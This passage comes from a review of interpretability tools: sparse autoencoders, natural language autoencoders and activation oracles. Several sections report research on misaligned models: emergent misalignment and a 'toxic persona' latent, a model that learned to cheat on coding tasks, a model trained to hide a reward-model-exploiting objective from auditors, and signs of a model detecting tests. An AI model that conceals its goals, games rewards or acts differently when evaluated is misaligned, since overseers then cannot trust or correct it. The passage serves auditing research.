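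Without the weighting, however, the SAE did worse than the raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons and was ahead by at most 0.012 in the other three. This may be because the useful information was in rare latents, which tend to contribute little to ordinary averages. The comparison also doesn't show whether any single latent corresponds to a variable that the model uses, because matching relies on many latents at once. Running MIB's answer-position test on trained and random dictionaries of the same size would address that more directly.

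## Finding units that nobody had hypothesised

The benchmarks above test for variables that researchers already knew about. A bigger complaint about the task-first approach is that it may miss variables they don't know about. Distributed alignment search can show whether Llama stores the sum of two numbers, but only after someone suggests that it might. A failed prediction sometimes points to a missing variable, as it did in the GPT-2 experiment with "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", but the first guess has to be nearly right. When a model does something strange, researchers may not have a guess to start from.

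### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are useful for finding concepts nobody had hypothesised. SAEs have done badly on tasks that start from a named concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model flatter its users less, but well on tasks where the goal is to find the concept.

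An SAE can produce a list of concepts to consider, which probes and prompts cannot. Once a concept has been named, there are better tools than an SAE for working with it, such as a probe to detect it or a prompt to steer a model towards it.

One example starts with news headlines and a measure of how many readers engaged with each. Researchers train an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts, and pick out the latents that predict engagement. A language model then describes each of these latents, and each description becomes a hypothesis about headlines. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. However, these hypotheses are about headlines, and they could hold even if the embedding network didn't use the concepts for anything.

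Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this. A latent for animals in general would have been much less informative.

Peng and colleagues point out that an unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work. A latent that misses half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector of protests, but it can still give a researcher the idea that protests matter. The researcher can then test that idea without the latent.

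This explains how SAEs can score badly on benchmarks and still lead to discoveries. But testing the suggested units afterwards only filters out bad ones and doesn't reveal any that are missing. A dictionary with no good latent for a variable that a model is known to use would probably also have missed that variable if nobody had known about it. Benchmark scores are therefore still useful for discovery, as a rough guide to how much a dictionary misses.

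### The toxic persona

The best-known discovery of this kind concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers found that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also became malicious in unrelated conversations. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples.) Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training the model on bad advice. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

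It isn't obvious what variable to look for here, because "bad car advice" and "generally evil" are such different descriptions. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations on ordinary text. They then narrowed the list as follows:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most.
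2. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations and measured how often its answers became malicious.
3. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect, limiting the strength of each push so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

The most effective latent, called the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving the model a character to play. Several of the other nine latents had to do with sarcasm.

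Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models much less so. The change in the latent's activity also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. In models trained on a mix of good and bad data, the latent's activity rose noticeably with only 5% bad data, but the test prompts didn't reveal misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

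The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other ways. This is some of the better evidence for the unit, because nobody had used that model to choose the latent.

The SAE produced a persona latent that nobody had specified in advance. But it also produced two million other latents, and the researchers used a known behaviour to choose among them. They also tried ranking the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, few enough for someone to read through. Finding out which of the hundred caused the misbehaviour would still have required a way to measure misbehaviour.

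So the search needed a task, meaning a chosen behaviour, but not a hypothesised algorithm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew about the behaviour, could reproduce and grade it, and were comparing models before and after a brief change.

It's less clear that the latent is the right unit. Pushing GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction made it recommend more crimes but didn't increase its factual errors, while a sarcasm latent could produce factual errors. No single latent reproduced the pattern of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. Several units may be involved, or the SAE may have divided them up wrongly.

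The general finding has held up in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used SAEs on four open-weight models and again found latents for deception, sarcasm and personas that evade safety training. Steering with single latents made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and restored nearly normal behaviour in misaligned models. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

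### Galaxies and volunteers

In the Galaxy Zoo project, volunteers classify galaxies by answering a branching series of questions about images. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, asked whether SAEs could find features that the questions leave out. They used images from the Euclid space telescope and two networks, one trained to predict the volunteers' answers and one trained to fill in images that were 90% hidden.

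They compared SAE latents with principal components. For each feature, they found the volunteer category it correlated with most strongly. The table gives the average of these correlations for the leading features.

| Network | Features compared | Principal components | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on volunteers' answers | First 5 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Trained on volunteers' answers | First 64 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
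| Trained to fill in images | First 5 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Trained to fill in images | First 64 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Random features scored 0.04 or less. In the first network, a few principal components captured the main categories very well, but the rest were mostly noise. The SAE had many more latents with some connection to a category. The second network's high scores are less impressive than they look, because many of its features responded to image faults, such as saturated stars, for which Galaxy Zoo has its own categories.

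The discoveries are the latents that didn't fit the volunteers' questions. One responded to dust lanes in edge-on disc galaxies, and another to elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. Astronomers already knew about dust lanes, but the scheme that the first network learned from didn't include them.

In this case, the unit came from structure alone, and no later test made it more credible. The correlations can't help, because a latent scores well when it matches a category people already have, so a real discovery would tend to score badly. Wu and Walmsley didn't intervene on the latents, so we don't know whether either network uses dust lanes for anything. That may not matter to an astronomer looking for unusual galaxies, who can check the images.

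### A hidden objective

Anthropic set a harder test by training a model to keep a secret. It first trained the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, on invented documents about a study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the study, reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. An auditor has to discover both the odd habits and their common cause, which is that the model exploits what it knows about reward models.

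In earlier work, AI agents acting as auditors succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the audit with an SAE trained on generic text. The agents found latents for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The SAE didn't reliably help in any version of the test.

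Peng and colleagues' argument does not address this weakness. Nobody had to hypothesise chocolate to find it, but the concept that explained the chocolate wasn't in the dictionary, and more testing of the latents would not have added it.

### Putting activations into words

The tool that did help in that audit was a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a passage of English instead of a list of latents. Its two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short descriptions of the activation. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original activation from those descriptions.

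If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Researchers score the result by comparing this error with that from always guessing the average activation. In the Claude models they tested, NLAs removed 60–80% of this baseline error.

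The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs they turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries of text written by another Claude model, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely worsens the reconstructions, so the descriptions don't seem to contain much hidden code.

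In the audit, agents with an NLA could find the model's secret without access to its training data. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and read that this was a known bias of reward models. The verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the invented study and might have supplied some of the explanation from its own knowledge. However, an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models, so the activations do seem to affect the explanation.

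An NLA has no dictionary and doesn't divide the activation into parts, so it gives the activation's content without identifying a vehicle for each piece. If a description mentions both Russian and a medical question, it doesn't show which directions carry each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this limitation.

Researchers can get a direction indirectly, by editing a description. In the rhyming example, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the two resulting activations. Adding this difference to the activation of Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of the first line changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. They can then test the direction as a candidate unit in the usual way.

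In the most persuasive example, nobody would have known what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They began to suspect faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The idea came from the NLA's descriptions, but the evidence that made it credible came from changing the prompt and searching the training data.

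### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction is the wrong test of a description. A passport number identifies a person without describing them, and a sentence could lead the reconstructor to the right activation while being wrong about what that activation does. They prefer interventions, where the check is separate from the explanation. For example, researchers found that a feature for Texas was active while Claude Haiku 3.5 worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

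Their objection is strongest for claims about what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions mentioning a test, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. The rate mostly fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld note that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, so, as with the plural detector described earlier, the experiment can show that the state matters without showing what it represents.

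NLAs also produce false claims. Given a text on Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims are more often true when they concern general themes rather than details, and when they recur at neighbouring words rather than appearing in isolation. Deleting true claims tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true.

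*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs on questions with known answers. Qwen3-8B was asked for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The activations evidently held information that Qwen couldn't otherwise report.

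As training continued, scores on the period of a book and on methods for solving maths problems rose and then fell, while the reconstructions kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld, since a description can become better at identifying an activation while becoming less useful to a reader. Near the end of training, rewarding the verbaliser for true statements made its claims more accurate, but doing so throughout made the descriptions vague.

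NLAs seem weakest at identifying causes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether activation-based tools help predict which edits to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools, which included NLAs, improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. The descriptions often mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

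### Asking activations questions

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after an activation. The user can supply one or more activations and ask any question about them.

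Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the prompts either. Their oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. An oracle doesn't specify any unit, and they say that it trades mechanistic understanding for simple questions and answers.

An oracle also needs a question, which brings back part of the problem with starting from a hypothesis, because an auditor who asks for the secret word already suspects that there is one. A leading question can also prompt a plausible guess, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian than they would to an oracle's "yes".

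Another worry is text inversion, in which the oracle works out the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the text matched or beat such methods on some common tests. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that inversion explains many apparent successes and that oracles give vague answers and invent details when pressed.

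The secret-word models help rule this out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to models hiding the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The descriptions named the right word at 14–27% of positions. All three versions of each model received the same text, so the differences between their descriptions must have come from the activations.

Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly also helps. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that an oracle's single answers about secret words were right 46.6% of the time. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only a fifth of the cases met that threshold. Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer could still be wrong on questions where nobody knows the truth.

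*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) keeps an explicit set of units. One network compresses activations into a few active concepts, and a second predicts the upcoming text from those concepts alone. The concepts therefore have to be useful for prediction, whereas an SAE's latents only have to reconstruct the activation. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt (2025) defends this design on practical grounds, arguing that sparse features are good because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. He thereby drops the claim that the features are the network's own units, which most structure-first researchers wanted to establish.

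### Combining the two approaches

In most of these examples, a decomposition or a description suggested a unit, and a test on some behaviour made it believable. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the choice of unit should itself be a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a network is organised in whatever units their method returns, whether neurons, latents or circuits. Their principles fit a procedure that uses both approaches:

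1. Decompose the activations or weights, and record the choices behind the decomposition, such as the layer and the training text.
2. Propose a variable that one or more of the parts might carry.
3. Predict what an intervention on that variable should change and what it should leave alone.
4. Test the prediction on new data.
5. Revise the units if the prediction fails or if different units predict better, and repeat.

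The coloured shapes from earlier show how this could work. Suppose an SAE has learned a latent for each combination, such as "blue square" and "red circle", but the next layer reads only colour. Someone looking through the labels notices that several include "blue" and proposes colour as the variable. They average the directions for blue squares and blue circles, do the same for red, and subtract. The shapes cancel, which leaves

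(blue − red)/√2

Subtracting √2 times this direction from the activation for a blue triangle gives the activation for a red triangle. If colour is the unit, the network should now treat the triangle as red, even though the direction came only from squares and circles. There would be no reason to expect this if the units were combinations such as "blue square". So the researcher can replace nine latents with a colour variable that was never in the dictionary.

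The third step requires more than a change in the output, because an intervention can have an effect without revealing what a part does. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing it stops a finch from singing properly, but the song recovers after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions downstream. A prediction about which later quantities should change, and which shouldn't, is less likely to come true by accident.

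For the last step, they cite Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable SAE latents, which might lead a researcher to replace single directions with planes. A researcher can also switch to finer units, for example by running targeted parameter decomposition on the inputs where a prediction failed.

Critics of the structure-first approach are likely to object that the first decomposition still limits which units anyone can propose. Colour was easy to recover because the labels mentioned it. If the SAE had missed colour, perhaps because it accounted for little of the activation's variance, nothing in the list would have suggested it. Hu and colleagues partly concede this when they say that every inference depends on how researchers measured the network, a principle that applies to all their others. They argue from earlier studies and don't run the whole procedure themselves, so they don't show how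 often it would recover from a poor first decomposition.

The hidden-objective audit suggests that the objection is serious. An auditor could have repeated the five steps many times with the generic SAE, learning more about chocolate each time without finding the missing concept. Changing the method revealed that concept, but only at the right layer. A failed prediction can warn researchers that they have missed a variable if they test a behaviour that the variable affects. Using several kinds of decomposition at several layers improves the odds of finding such variables, but researchers still can't count the ones that every decomposition has missed.
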